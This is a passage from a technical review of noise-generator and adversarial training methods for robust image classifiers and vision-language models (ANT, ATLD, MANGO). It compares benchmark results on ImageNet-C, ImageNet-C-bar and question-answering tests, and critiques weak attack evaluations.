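Panda and Roy's templates avoided this result because they could not contain information about the label. Loss-raising noise does contain it, since it differs from loss-lowering noise only in sign, but training recomputes the noise for each batch using the current network. If the network began to predict labels from the noise, the next gradient would change the noise to counteract this.

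The lower test errors are good evidence that loss-raising noise improves generalisation, at least compared with no noise. The comparison with Gaussian noise is weak because You and colleagues used only one standard deviation for it, 0.0075, which is very small. They tested robustness only with a one-step attack. At a limit of 8, their VGG-16 scored 61.0%, compared with 53.9% for training on one-step perturbations of the input and 33.8% for ordinary training.

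They also claim that the noise leads networks to extract cleaner feature maps. Their evidence is a set of pictures from the first layer of LeNet-5, a small early network, trained on images of clothing. The six maps in each row show sharper outlines after training with loss-raising noise and blurred ones after training with loss-lowering noise. But the researchers didn't measure sharpness or the amount of noise in the maps. Before plotting, they also passed the outputs through a function that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, so larger outputs would give pictures with more contrast even if the layer detected the same patterns. The pictures therefore can't establish that the network stopped using faint patterns.

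### Perturbing images without distorting the dataset

All the noise described so far depends on the classification loss. Qian and colleagues object that raising this loss pushes examples towards the decision boundary.

Suppose cats have an average of 1 on some feature and dogs an average of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the boundary is at 0. About 0.04% of the animals are on the wrong side. An attacker who may move each example by 0.5 moves every cat down and every dog up, so the averages become 0.5 and −0.5, and about 5% are on the wrong side. If the boundary is curved, neighbouring examples also move in different directions, so the groups change shape. If the boundary is in the wrong place, as it is early in training, the perturbations depend on that error. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional points, where ordinary adversarial training destroys the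 arrangement of the data and produces a distorted boundary.

One objection is that if an attacker can make these moves at test time, a robust classifier has to handle the crowded, distorted data. Training on gentler perturbations preserves the shape of the dataset but leaves out the cases that matter most.

Their method, Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution (ATLD), instead compares the perturbed images with the clean ones as a group. From the output $h_\theta(x)$ of the classifier's last hidden layer, a discriminator $D_W$ estimates the probability that the image was perturbed. Its objective is

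$$V(\theta,W)=\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\log D_W\big(h_\theta(x_i^{\text{adv}})\big)+\log\big(1-D_W(h_\theta(x_i))\big)\Big].$$

If the two groups have the same distribution, the discriminator can do no better than answer one half every time, and $V/N$ is $-\log4\approx-1.39$. If it can separate them perfectly, $V/N$ approaches zero. The maximum of $V$ therefore measures the difference between the two distributions, specifically their Jensen–Shannon divergence. (The paper prints the last term as $1-\log D_W$, which has no maximum. The form above is the standard one for this divergence.)

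The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^N L(\theta,x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)+\max_W V(\theta,W)\Big\},\qquad x_i^{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\log D_W\big(h_\theta(x')\big).$$

Each round of training has three parts. One gradient step produces the perturbed images:

$$x_i^{\text{adv}}=x_i+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log D_W(h_\theta(x_i))\big).$$

The discriminator then learns to tell perturbed images from clean ones. The classifier learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to make their hidden-layer outputs indistinguishable from those of clean images.

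The discriminator learns from the whole dataset, but once its weights are fixed, each perturbation depends on one image, so the method is global only in a limited sense. Labels also influence the perturbations indirectly, because Qian and colleagues train the discriminator to predict the class as well. They do this because, with ten classes, the hidden-layer outputs form several clusters, and a discriminator could fail to detect differences in some of them.

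### The correction at test time

ATLD uses the discriminator again after training. Before classifying an image, it takes one gradient step to make the image look less like a perturbed one:

$$x\leftarrow x-\epsilon_d\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log D_W(h_\theta(x))\big).$$

The size $\epsilon_d$ is 16, twice the limit on the attacker. The correction lowers accuracy on clean images, so a variant called ATLD+ halves the correction when the discriminator's output is between 0.3 and 0.7. This raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.4% to 90.8%.

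The table compares ATLD+ with ordinary adversarial training and with Feature Scattering, an earlier method that perturbs the images of a batch together, also without labels. Each change is limited to 8, and the long attack is projected gradient descent with 100 steps.

| Dataset | Training | Clean images (%) | One step (%) | 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 85.7 | 54.9 | 44.8 |
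| | Feature Scattering | 90.0 | 78.4 | 68.6 |
| | ATLD+ | 90.8 | 84.4 | 74.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 59.9 | 28.5 | 22.3 |
| | Feature Scattering | 73.9 | 61.0 | 46.2 |
| | ATLD+ | 68.2 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 93.9 | 68.4 | 46.0 |
| | Feature Scattering | 96.2 | 83.5 | 52.0 |
| | ATLD+ | 92.4 | 90.3 | 71.0 |

These would be very large gains, but other results in the paper suggest that the attacks were too weak. On SVHN, ATLD with the full correction scores 85.9% on clean images and 89.1% under the one-step attack, so the attack raises accuracy instead of lowering it. On CIFAR-10, it scores 79.5% under a 20-step white-box attack, but only 76.3% under perturbations computed on a different, adversarially trained network. An attacker who knows the weights could use those same perturbations, so a good white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much.

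Both signs point to masked gradients, meaning that the network's gradients no longer lead to the perturbations that would fool it. Feature Scattering has the same problem. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 68.6% to 36.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks, according to the paper's own comparison.

### Attacks adapted to the correction

Qian and colleagues tried attacks that take the discriminator into account. One raised the losses of the classifier and the discriminator together for 20 steps. On CIFAR-10, ATLD scored 80.4% under this attack, slightly more than under the plain attack on the classifier. The joint attack uses more information but was less effective, so it is probably not working properly. None of the attacks they describe computes how the correction will change the perturbed image.

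Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) ran the missing test in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, using the published code and trained networks. They changed the code only to let gradients pass through the correction step. The correction is a single differentiable step, so they could attack the complete defence directly. They used an improved form of projected gradient descent with two loss functions and up to 100 random restarts.

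| ATLD on CIFAR-10, limit of 8 | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| With the correction, as first reported | 65.1 |
| With the correction, measured by Croce and colleagues | 12.6 |
| Without the correction, measured by Croce and colleagues | 7.7 |

Without the correction, the same network had scored 65.4% under a weaker, 100-step attack. So the training itself had produced almost no robustness, and the correction wasn't the only failure. By comparison, Qian and colleagues list 44.0% for ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack.

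The first reported figure was so high because the attack computed its perturbations on networks without the correction. The correction can shift each number by twice as much as the attack did, so a perturbation computed without it may stop working once it is applied. An attack that includes the correction in its computation can find perturbations that still work.

A revised version of the ATLD paper reports that ATLD+ has an accuracy under AutoAttack of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 and 32.4% on CIFAR-100. It does not cite the evaluation by Croce and colleagues, who describe AutoAttack as unsuited to defences that change their input at test time. The revised figures therefore do not refute the measured 12.6%. Per-example perturbations may still distort the data, but ATLD's results are not good evidence that avoiding the distortion makes a classifier robust.

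The discriminator in ATLD is in effect a detector of adversarial images. Perturbation Forgery (CVPR 2025) makes training such a detector its main goal. It exposes the detector to more kinds of noise by varying the distribution of the training noise and masking some global noise to make it local. A detector can reject a suspicious image, but it doesn't change which features the classifier uses, and an attacker who knows the detector can target it along with the classifier.

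### What the designs cost

The designs differ in cost as much as in method.

| Design | Input | Reach of the noise | What training the noise rewards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu | Image, label or random numbers | Whole image | Higher classification loss | Five generator steps per classifier step |
| Mopuri and colleagues | Ten random numbers | Whole image | Changed predictions and variety | One training run against a fixed classifier |
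| Panda and Roy | None; 64 stored templates | Whole image | Lower classification loss | Slightly longer training |
| You and colleagues | Gradient of the loss | Pixels and hidden layers | Higher classification loss | About twice the training time |
| Qian and colleagues | Image and discriminator | Whole image | Hidden-layer outputs unlike those of clean images | An extra network, and a correction at test time |

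You et al. avoid most of the extra training time by storing a gradient for each class and reusing it on the next batch. One pass through CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 then takes 15.8 seconds, compared with 27.6 seconds with fresh gradients and 14.3 seconds without noise. Test error rises from 6.2% to 6.3%.

ATLD takes about 25% less time per pass than seven-step adversarial training because it computes each perturbation in one step. It is less clear how much its correction slows classification at test time. Qian and colleagues measured 25 seconds for the whole CIFAR-10 test set with or without the correction, which they attribute to the time spent loading data, but Croce and colleagues found that the correction made classification about four times slower.

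## How far the protection extends to other corruptions and to attacks

A network that withstands the noise it was trained on may still fail in fog or under an attack computed for a single image. Rusak and colleagues attacked the networks they had trained with noise, and they also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean images (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | Attack of L2 size 0.12 (%) | Attack of L-infinity size 0.001 (%) |
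|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 18.1 |
| Gaussian noise, one level of 0.5 | 75.3 | 49.4 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| ANT with 1-by-1 kernels | 75.7 | 51.1 | 50.1 | 28.6 |
| Adversarial training | 60.5 | 29.1 | 58.1 | 58.5 |

Both kinds of noise training helped a little against these attacks, but the generator improved on fixed noise by only 0.5 to 1.1 points. The attacks were very weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would round the change away. The usual limit of 8 brightness steps is 31 times as large. Rusak and colleagues wanted only to check that noise training had not made the network easier to attack. ANT gives little protection against attacks of more usual strength.

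Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 10 points and clean accuracy by more. The adversarially trained network's accuracy on the corrupted images was 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary network. Nearly half of the drop on ImageNet-C came from fog, where accuracy fell from 45.8% to 5.8%, and low contrast, where it fell from 39.1% to 7.8%. On pixelated images, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 53.4%.

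Universal adversarial training had a similar effect on AlexNet. Average accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose from 9.9% to 18.5%, while accuracy in fog fell from 18.1% to 4.3%. The overall score rose only slightly, from 21.1% to 22.2%.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

Ford and colleagues argue that a network's errors on noisy images and its errors under attack have the same cause. If a network misclassifies some noisy copies of an image, it should also misclassify some images very close to the original, which an attack can find. The argument starts with a linear classifier.

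1. The decision boundary of a linear classifier is flat. All the errors around a correctly classified image are on the far side of it, at some distance $d$ or more.
2. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at each number, this part is a single Gaussian value with the same standard deviation, however many numbers the image has.
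3. A noisy copy is an error if this part exceeds $d$. With $\Phi(t)$ as the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below $t$, the error rate $\mu$ and the distance are related by

$$\mu=1-\Phi(d/\sigma),\qquad d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

4. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ therefore puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself has an L2 size of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image and 39 on a 224-by-224 image, so an attack needs only a small fraction of the size of the noise.

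Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula holds for deep networks, whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images were close to the line the formula predicts. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with its nearest errors farther away than predicted.

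The formula can fail badly for a single image. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to one photograph of a panda made the network label 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But another attack produced the label "indri", a lemur, at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Ford and colleagues do not report how many copies received that label.

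The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to a set of errors of any shape, as long as its probability $\mu$ is below one half. It guarantees that at least half of all noisy copies are within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy as far from an error as possible. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, keeping the typical noisy copy at least 5 away from every error requires an error rate below $10^{-15}$.

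However, this theorem is about noisy images, while most attacks start from clean ones. A classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5 from a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere else. It would misclassify almost every noisy copy at $\sigma=0.1$, because the copies are about 5.5 away, yet no small attack on the clean image would succeed. The conclusion about clean images therefore depends on boundaries being roughly flat.

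Measurements by Rusak and colleagues suggest that noise training curves the decision boundary. With a flat boundary, the amount of noise a network tolerates and the distance to its nearest error grow in proportion. ANT raised the median size of Gaussian noise needed for a mistake from 39.0 to 136.7, a factor of 3.5. If the boundary had stayed flat, an attack of size 0.12 on the ANT network should do about as much harm as one of size 0.034 does to the ordinary network. Interpolating between the ordinary network's accuracies at 0 and 0.12 predicts an accuracy of about 65%, but the measured accuracy was 50.1%. Ford and colleagues observed the same tendency in their own networks, where noise training did more to raise the tolerated noise level and adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error.

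### Where the two accounts conflict

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also improves robustness to many kinds of corruption, which seems to contradict the ImageNet-C results. Their evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of the same kind built from CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on it was 76.3% after ordinary training, 80.9% after adversarial training and 81.2% after training with Gaussian noise of up to 0.1. They had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to test.

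The two studies' results agree for fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. The geometric argument does not apply to fog or contrast, because neither is random noise around an image. An average over 15 corruptions, only three of which are noise, is therefore a poor test of the argument.

The results do conflict on noise. Adversarial training raised accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10-C, but lowered it from 27.0% to 19.1% for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. Accuracy hardly changed for a larger ResNet-152 (34.3% and 34.4%). Lower clean accuracy explains some of the drop for the ResNet-50. JPEG compression may also explain some of it, since the ImageNet-C files are compressed, unlike those of CIFAR-10-C.

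Ford and colleagues themselves report a clearer exception on MNIST. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits scored 78.2%, while an ordinary one scored 96.9%. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to round its input to black or white. A threshold at 0.5 undoes any change of up to 0.3 to a black or white pixel, but Gaussian noise of that strength pushes about 5% of the pixels across the threshold. Rounding works against the attack used in training and violates the assumption that the boundary is nearly flat.

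Ford and colleagues also recommend testing new defences on noisy images as a quick check. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. Such a check might have raised early doubts about ATLD, whose reported robustness disappeared under better attacks. But the results can be misleading. ANT passes the check although it has little resistance to attacks, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fails it on ImageNet-C although it withstood the weak attacks far better than the other networks.

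### High and low frequencies

The frequencies that make up an image may explain the losses in fog and at low contrast. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form edges, fine texture and, at the extreme, patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) points out that photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all of them.

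Noise therefore masks the high frequencies first. A classifier trained with noise should rely more on low frequencies, much as a denoising autoencoder suppresses the directions in which images vary little. Fog and low contrast mainly change low frequencies, so they should harm this classifier more than one trained without noise.

Yin and colleagues tested this by adding one wave at a time, always with the same L2 norm, to test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations made far fewer errors at high frequencies, but more than the ordinary network at the lowest ones.

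They also trained networks that could use only part of the frequency range. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on uncompressed ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 44.9 | 58.3 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise training | 74.3 | 69.6 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| Low frequencies only | 70.8 | 49.0 | 67.9 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
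| Lowest frequencies removed | 75.0 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
| AutoAugment | 77.3 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 65.3 | 56.6 |

Restricting a network to low frequencies changed its accuracy in the same directions as noise training, and removing the lowest frequencies had the opposite effect. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the filters change only which frequencies are available. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations such as rotations and colour changes, improved accuracy on all four corruptions. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark includes them.

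The measured harm from noise training depends on how researchers run the test. Noise training lowered the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 network in fog by 6 points on uncompressed images, but by only 0.1 points on the published JPEG files (from 52.4% to 52.3%), because compression hurt the ordinary network more. When Rusak and colleagues retrained the same architecture with their own recipe, accuracy on the JPEG files rose slightly in fog (from 42.2% to 43.6%) and at low contrast (from 41.0% to 43.3%). Their overall gain on ImageNet-C was 8.6 points, compared with 3.9 for Ford and colleagues, so the architecture does not explain the difference between the two studies.

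A noise generator that imitates the frequencies of a corruption may not help against it and can even do harm. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more tolerant of low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies.

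Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations were spread across the whole frequency range when the target was an ordinary network, but were mostly low-frequency when it was adversarially trained. Removing high frequencies is therefore not a defence against them. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity from the gradient of a network's output with respect to the image, and found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

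A network that shifts towards low frequencies overall may still use a high-frequency pattern linked to the label. The checkerboard on the cat pictures is a single wave, and noise spread over all frequencies hides the faint, varied detail of photographs much better than it hides one regular pattern.

### Corruptions that resemble the training noise

A method can also do well on ImageNet-C because its training images happen to look like the test corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured this resemblance in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They represented each image operation by the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. They defined the distance between a training method and a corruption as the distance from the corruption to the closest of 100,000 operations sampled from the method.

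The distance is measured to the closest sample instead of the average because a network needs only a few relevant examples. A network trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise kept a low error on impulse noise until the share of noisy images was almost zero. Across 512 combinations of nine simple operations, a smaller distance went with a lower error, and the rank correlation exceeded 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C.

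To see what happens without such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They chose severities that made the new test, ImageNet-C-bar, about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network.

| Accuracy of a ResNet-50 (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| AutoAugment | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| Stylised images | 47.6 | 44.2 |
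| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 | 43.4 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 |
| ANT with 3-by-3 kernels | 51.2 | 46.1 |

ANT's advantage over ordinary training shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.8. ANT still does better than Patch Gaussian, whose advantage almost disappears, but worse than AugMix. These figures come from tests on uncompressed images, so they differ slightly from those of Rusak and colleagues.

ANT's protection looks narrower still when the ten corruptions are scored separately. Accuracy rose from 31.4% to 64.2% on blue sample noise, which scatters dark pixels over the image much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. It also rose by 15 and 8 points on two corruptions made of regular waves. Average accuracy on the other seven fell from 50.7% to 48.1%. The losses included brown noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, and a corruption that covers parts of the picture with a coarse checkerboard.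 The comparison is not exact, because Mintun and colleagues used the published ANT network, which was trained with different settings from their ordinary network. But the results give little reason to expect ANT to help against corruptions that look nothing like noise.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether noise has to match the damage. They used a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. For each kind of damage, they recorded how a hidden layer's outputs changed between the clean and damaged images. They then retrained the later layers on clean images while adding Gaussian noise to the hidden layer's outputs. This noise had the same variances and correlations as the recorded changes.

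Matching the correlations made a large difference. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with correlated noise taken from motion blur, 29% with independent noise of the same average variance and 30% with no noise. But noise taken from one natural kind of damage gave little or no protection against most others. A generator that learns one noise structure may have the same limitation, although Preble and colleagues computed their noise from examples rather than training a generator.

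Noise taken from one attack, by contrast, protected about equally well against other gradient-based attacks, as did noise taken from pictures with Gaussian noise. Under one such attack with a limit of 0.18 on the 0-to-1 scale, the noise taken from Gaussian pictures gave 33% accuracy, compared with 25% for noise taken from that attack itself. This supports the link that Ford and colleagues draw between random noise and adversarial examples. However, correlated noise helped much less against an attack that does not use gradients, so some of the protection may come from gradients that mislead the attack.

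### Corruption benchmarks in 2026

Recent work still uses both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) modifies the network's filters instead of its training images. During training, it compares each filter's response to clean and corrupted images, keeps the filters whose responses change least, and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it kept.

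The results are mean Corruption Errors, for which lower is better. The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C, without the method | With it | ImageNet-C-bar, without the method | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 72.4 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 | 61.5 | 66.1 | 65.0 |

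The method improves the ImageNet-C score by 4 to 5 points each time, but it changes the ImageNet-C-bar score by about 1 point at most, and in one case makes it worse. Mintun and colleagues found the same pattern five years earlier. The modern recipe alone improves both scores by at least 10 points, so its benefit does not depend on resemblance to ImageNet-C.

By the same measure, ANT with 1-by-1 kernels scored 62 on ImageNet-C in 2020 and fixed Gaussian noise scored 64, so both remain competitive on that benchmark for a ResNet-50. But comparisons between papers are rough, because AugMix scored 65 in tests by Rusak and colleagues and 72.8 in tests by Yang and colleagues.

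Changing the network brings larger gains. ConvNeXt-base, a newer design trained with a modern recipe, scores 53.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better) and 53.1 on ImageNet-C-bar without any noise generator. The method of Yang and colleagues improves the ImageNet-C score to 50.7 but lowers clean accuracy by about a point. A score of 50.7 corresponds to roughly 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 82.9% on clean images, so this network is still far from solving the benchmark. It is not necessarily the best score achieved, since larger networks exist.

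Yang and colleagues call a feature robust if a corruption changes it little, whether or not it predicts the label. By this definition, even the checkerboard feature would count as robust to Gaussian noise.

Pretraining on much more data also helps. Mintun and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a very large collection of weakly labelled photographs. Its accuracy was 61.9% on ImageNet-C and 60.8% on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 51.2% and 46.1% for the ResNet-50 trained with ANT. The ResNeXt-101 is also a larger network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that by 2021 a large pretrained model had overtaken a smaller one trained with a generator. None of these studies trained a generator against a large pretrained model, so we don't know whether such a model would still gain from one. Yang and colleagues improved ConvNeXt-base by 2.9 points,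 which suggests that strong networks can still benefit from extra robustness training, but the gain was smaller than the 5.0 points for the ResNet-50 with a modern recipe.

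## Noise generators in image-text training

Image-text models provide some evidence on whether large pretrained networks still benefit from a noise generator. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) introduces MANGO (Multimodal Adversarial Noise Generator), which adapts ANT to networks that answer questions about pictures.

Most of their experiments use UNITER, a transformer pretrained on pairs of images and texts, with 12 layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. An object detector with fixed weights first picks out regions of the picture, such as a dog or a table, and turns each into an embedding. Each word or part of a word in the question also becomes an embedding. UNITER processes all the embeddings together, and a small added network turns the result into a score for each possible answer.

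### Why the noise moves from pixels to embeddings

Adding noise to the pixels would be awkward because the detector's weights don't change, so it could not learn to tolerate the noise. Words are not numbers, so it is easier to add noise to their embeddings, for example by adding 0.1 to one of the numbers in the embedding of "dog".

Moving the noise from pixels to embeddings also changes which patterns it can hide. Suppose a camera trace appears as one direction in a 768-number embedding, and the noise has an L2 size of 1. Noise spread evenly over all directions typically has a component of only $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$ along the trace. A generator can put nearly all the noise along that direction, making the component almost 28 times as large. ANT's pixel noise could not line up with a pattern in this way. A generator for embeddings could therefore hide a label-linked pattern that evenly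 spread noise of the same size leaves readable, though Li and colleagues did not plant such a pattern to test this.

*Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a third argument for adding noise to embeddings. A vision transformer multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix $P$ to get an embedding. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel therefore has covariance $\sigma^2PP^\top$ in the embedding, which is usually uneven. For example, an embedding coordinate that sums four pixels receives four times the noise variance of one that copies a single pixel.

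Choi and colleagues measured the noise variance in different directions of the embedding. The largest variance was 8.4 times the smallest for pixel noise and 1.15 times for embedding noise. Embedding noise also gave higher accuracy, at 82.3% against 80.2% on ImageNet and 80.9% against 79.3% on CUB, a set of bird photographs. They attribute the higher accuracy to the noise being more even. However, the two kinds of noise are also added in different places, so the comparison can't show whether evenness caused the improvement.

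The terms "local" and "global" also have different meanings here. MANGO's generator turns one random vector into noise for one embedding, so the noise is structured only within a region or a word, much as ANT's is structured only within a pixel. Li and colleagues still call this noise global because one distribution is used for the whole dataset, and they call perturbations computed for a single example local.

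### How MANGO trains

MANGO has one noise generator for image regions and another for words. Each is a small network of a few linear layers with nonlinear functions between them. Each generator takes Gaussian random numbers as input, and MANGO scales its output to an L2 norm of 1 before adding it to the embeddings.

Write $v$ for the region embeddings, $w$ for the word embeddings and $y$ for the answer. Let $p$ be the model's answer probabilities without noise and $q$ those with noise. The objective for the region generator $g_\phi$ is

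$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,v,w,y)+L(\theta,v+g_\phi(z),w,y)+\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the loss with noise. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p_a\log(p_a/q_a)$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If noise changes the probabilities of "white" and "blue" from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the two divergences add up to about 0.54. This term also reacts when the noise only rearranges the wrong answers. (The paper's formula puts $\beta$ in front of both noise terms, but its list of settings describes $\beta$ as the weight of the divergence. For one test $\beta$ is zero, which would otherwise switch the noise off.)

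The question-answering network updates its weights at every step to lower this objective. The generators accumulate gradients and update only every 20 or 40 steps, which saves computation. New generators replace them at regular intervals, as in ANT. ANT also stores earlier generators, and without them it did no better than fixed Gaussian noise. Li and colleagues do not describe storing earlier generators.

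MANGO also masks parts of the input at random. It sets the embeddings of some image regions, usually 15%, to zero and inserts tokens that stand for a missing word into the question. Li and colleagues added masking because their test data differ from the training data in ways that noise cannot reproduce. For example, training questions average 6.2 words, but those in two of the tests average 12.1 and 15.2.

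### Nine question-answering tests

Li and colleagues use "robustness" to mean accuracy on questions and pictures that differ from the training data. They did not test their models against attacks. The table compares their large model with the same pretrained network after plain fine-tuning, and with the best earlier system for each test.

| Test | What it measures | Earlier system | Large UNITER | With MANGO |
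|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Rephrasings | Accuracy on reworded questions | 56.59 | 67.64 | 68.33 |
| VQA-LOL Compose | Accuracy on yes-no questions joined by "and", "or" and "not" | 48.99 | 58.60 | 59.45 |
| VQA-LOL Supplement | The same, with questions built from captions and object lists | 50.54 | 55.95 | 60.50 |
| VQA-Introspect | Main question and sub-question both right | 50.05 | 57.64 | 62.14 |
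| GQA | Accuracy on questions that need several steps | 63.17 | 60.30 | 61.10 |
| IV-VQA | Answers that change when an irrelevant object disappears (lower is better) | 7.53 | 8.20 | 6.69 |
| CV-VQA | Counts that fail to drop by one when a counted object disappears (lower is better) | 78.44 | 36.66 | 35.52 |
| VQA-CP v2 | Accuracy when the common answers differ from training | 69.52 | 50.98 | 52.76 |
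| GQA-OOD | Accuracy when the mix of answers shifts | 52.70 | 53.65 | 56.40 |

All figures are percentages. Li and colleagues average these nine scores with accuracy on VQA v2, the standard test, counting the two scores where lower is better as negative. MANGO raises the average from 40.98 to 42.80 for base UNITER and from 43.37 to 45.27 for the large version.

More than a third of the base model's gain comes from one test, VQA-LOL Supplement, where plain UNITER scored exactly 50% on yes-no questions, the same as guessing. Nearly half of the large model's gain comes from that test and VQA-Introspect together.

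The main competing method is VILLA, which perturbs the same embeddings by projected gradient descent. It averages 42.37 with the base network and 44.33 with the large one. VILLA also uses adversarial perturbations during pretraining, so Li and colleagues also ran MANGO on VILLA's pretrained networks. The averages were 43.08 and 45.31, which are 0.71 and 0.98 higher than VILLA's. MANGO was also faster, at 1.44 seconds per training step against VILLA's 1.92, because a small generator replaces the repeated gradient calculations for each example.

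### What the pretrained network contributes

The paper's headline gains over earlier systems are much larger, but most of them come from UNITER. The largest is 42.92 points on CV-VQA, of which large UNITER without MANGO provides 41.78. UNITER also provides 11.05 of the 11.74 points on VQA-Rephrasings, and most of the gain on both VQA-LOL tests and on VQA-Introspect. The exceptions are GQA-OOD, where MANGO adds 2.75 of the 3.70 points, and IV-VQA, where UNITER alone is slightly worse than the earlier system.

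On IV-VQA, MANGO changes fewer answers than UNITER but is less accurate. Accuracy falls from 85.9% to 84.1% for the large model and from 83.4% to 82.7% for the base model. A model can change fewer answers by being consistently wrong, so the share of changed answers is an incomplete measure of robustness. The lower accuracy contradicts the paper's statement that MANGO improves on UNITER by every measure on this benchmark.

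VQA-CP v2 comes closest to testing whether a model has stopped relying on a misleading feature. In its training set, the first words of a question predict the answer. For example, if "white" is much more common than "blue" among the answers to colour questions, a model lowers its loss by favouring "white" regardless of the image. The test set has different common answers, so favouring the ones from training reduces accuracy.

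Large UNITER with MANGO scores 52.76% there, 1.78 points above plain UNITER, while VILLA scores 49.10%, slightly below plain UNITER. MUTANT, a specialised method, scores far higher at 69.52%, but it has the advantage of training on many additional pairs of images and questions designed for this problem. Noise plausibly helps so little because words like "what colour" give away the common answers but are also needed to understand the question, so noise strong enough to hide the clue would also hide what is being asked.

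GQA-OOD scores common and rare answers separately. With MANGO, the large model improves by 2.9 points on common answers and 2.5 points on rare ones, so it relies on common answers about as much as before. The base model improves by 0.6 points on common answers and 1.8 points on rare ones. A better overall score therefore does not prove that the network relies less on which answers are common.

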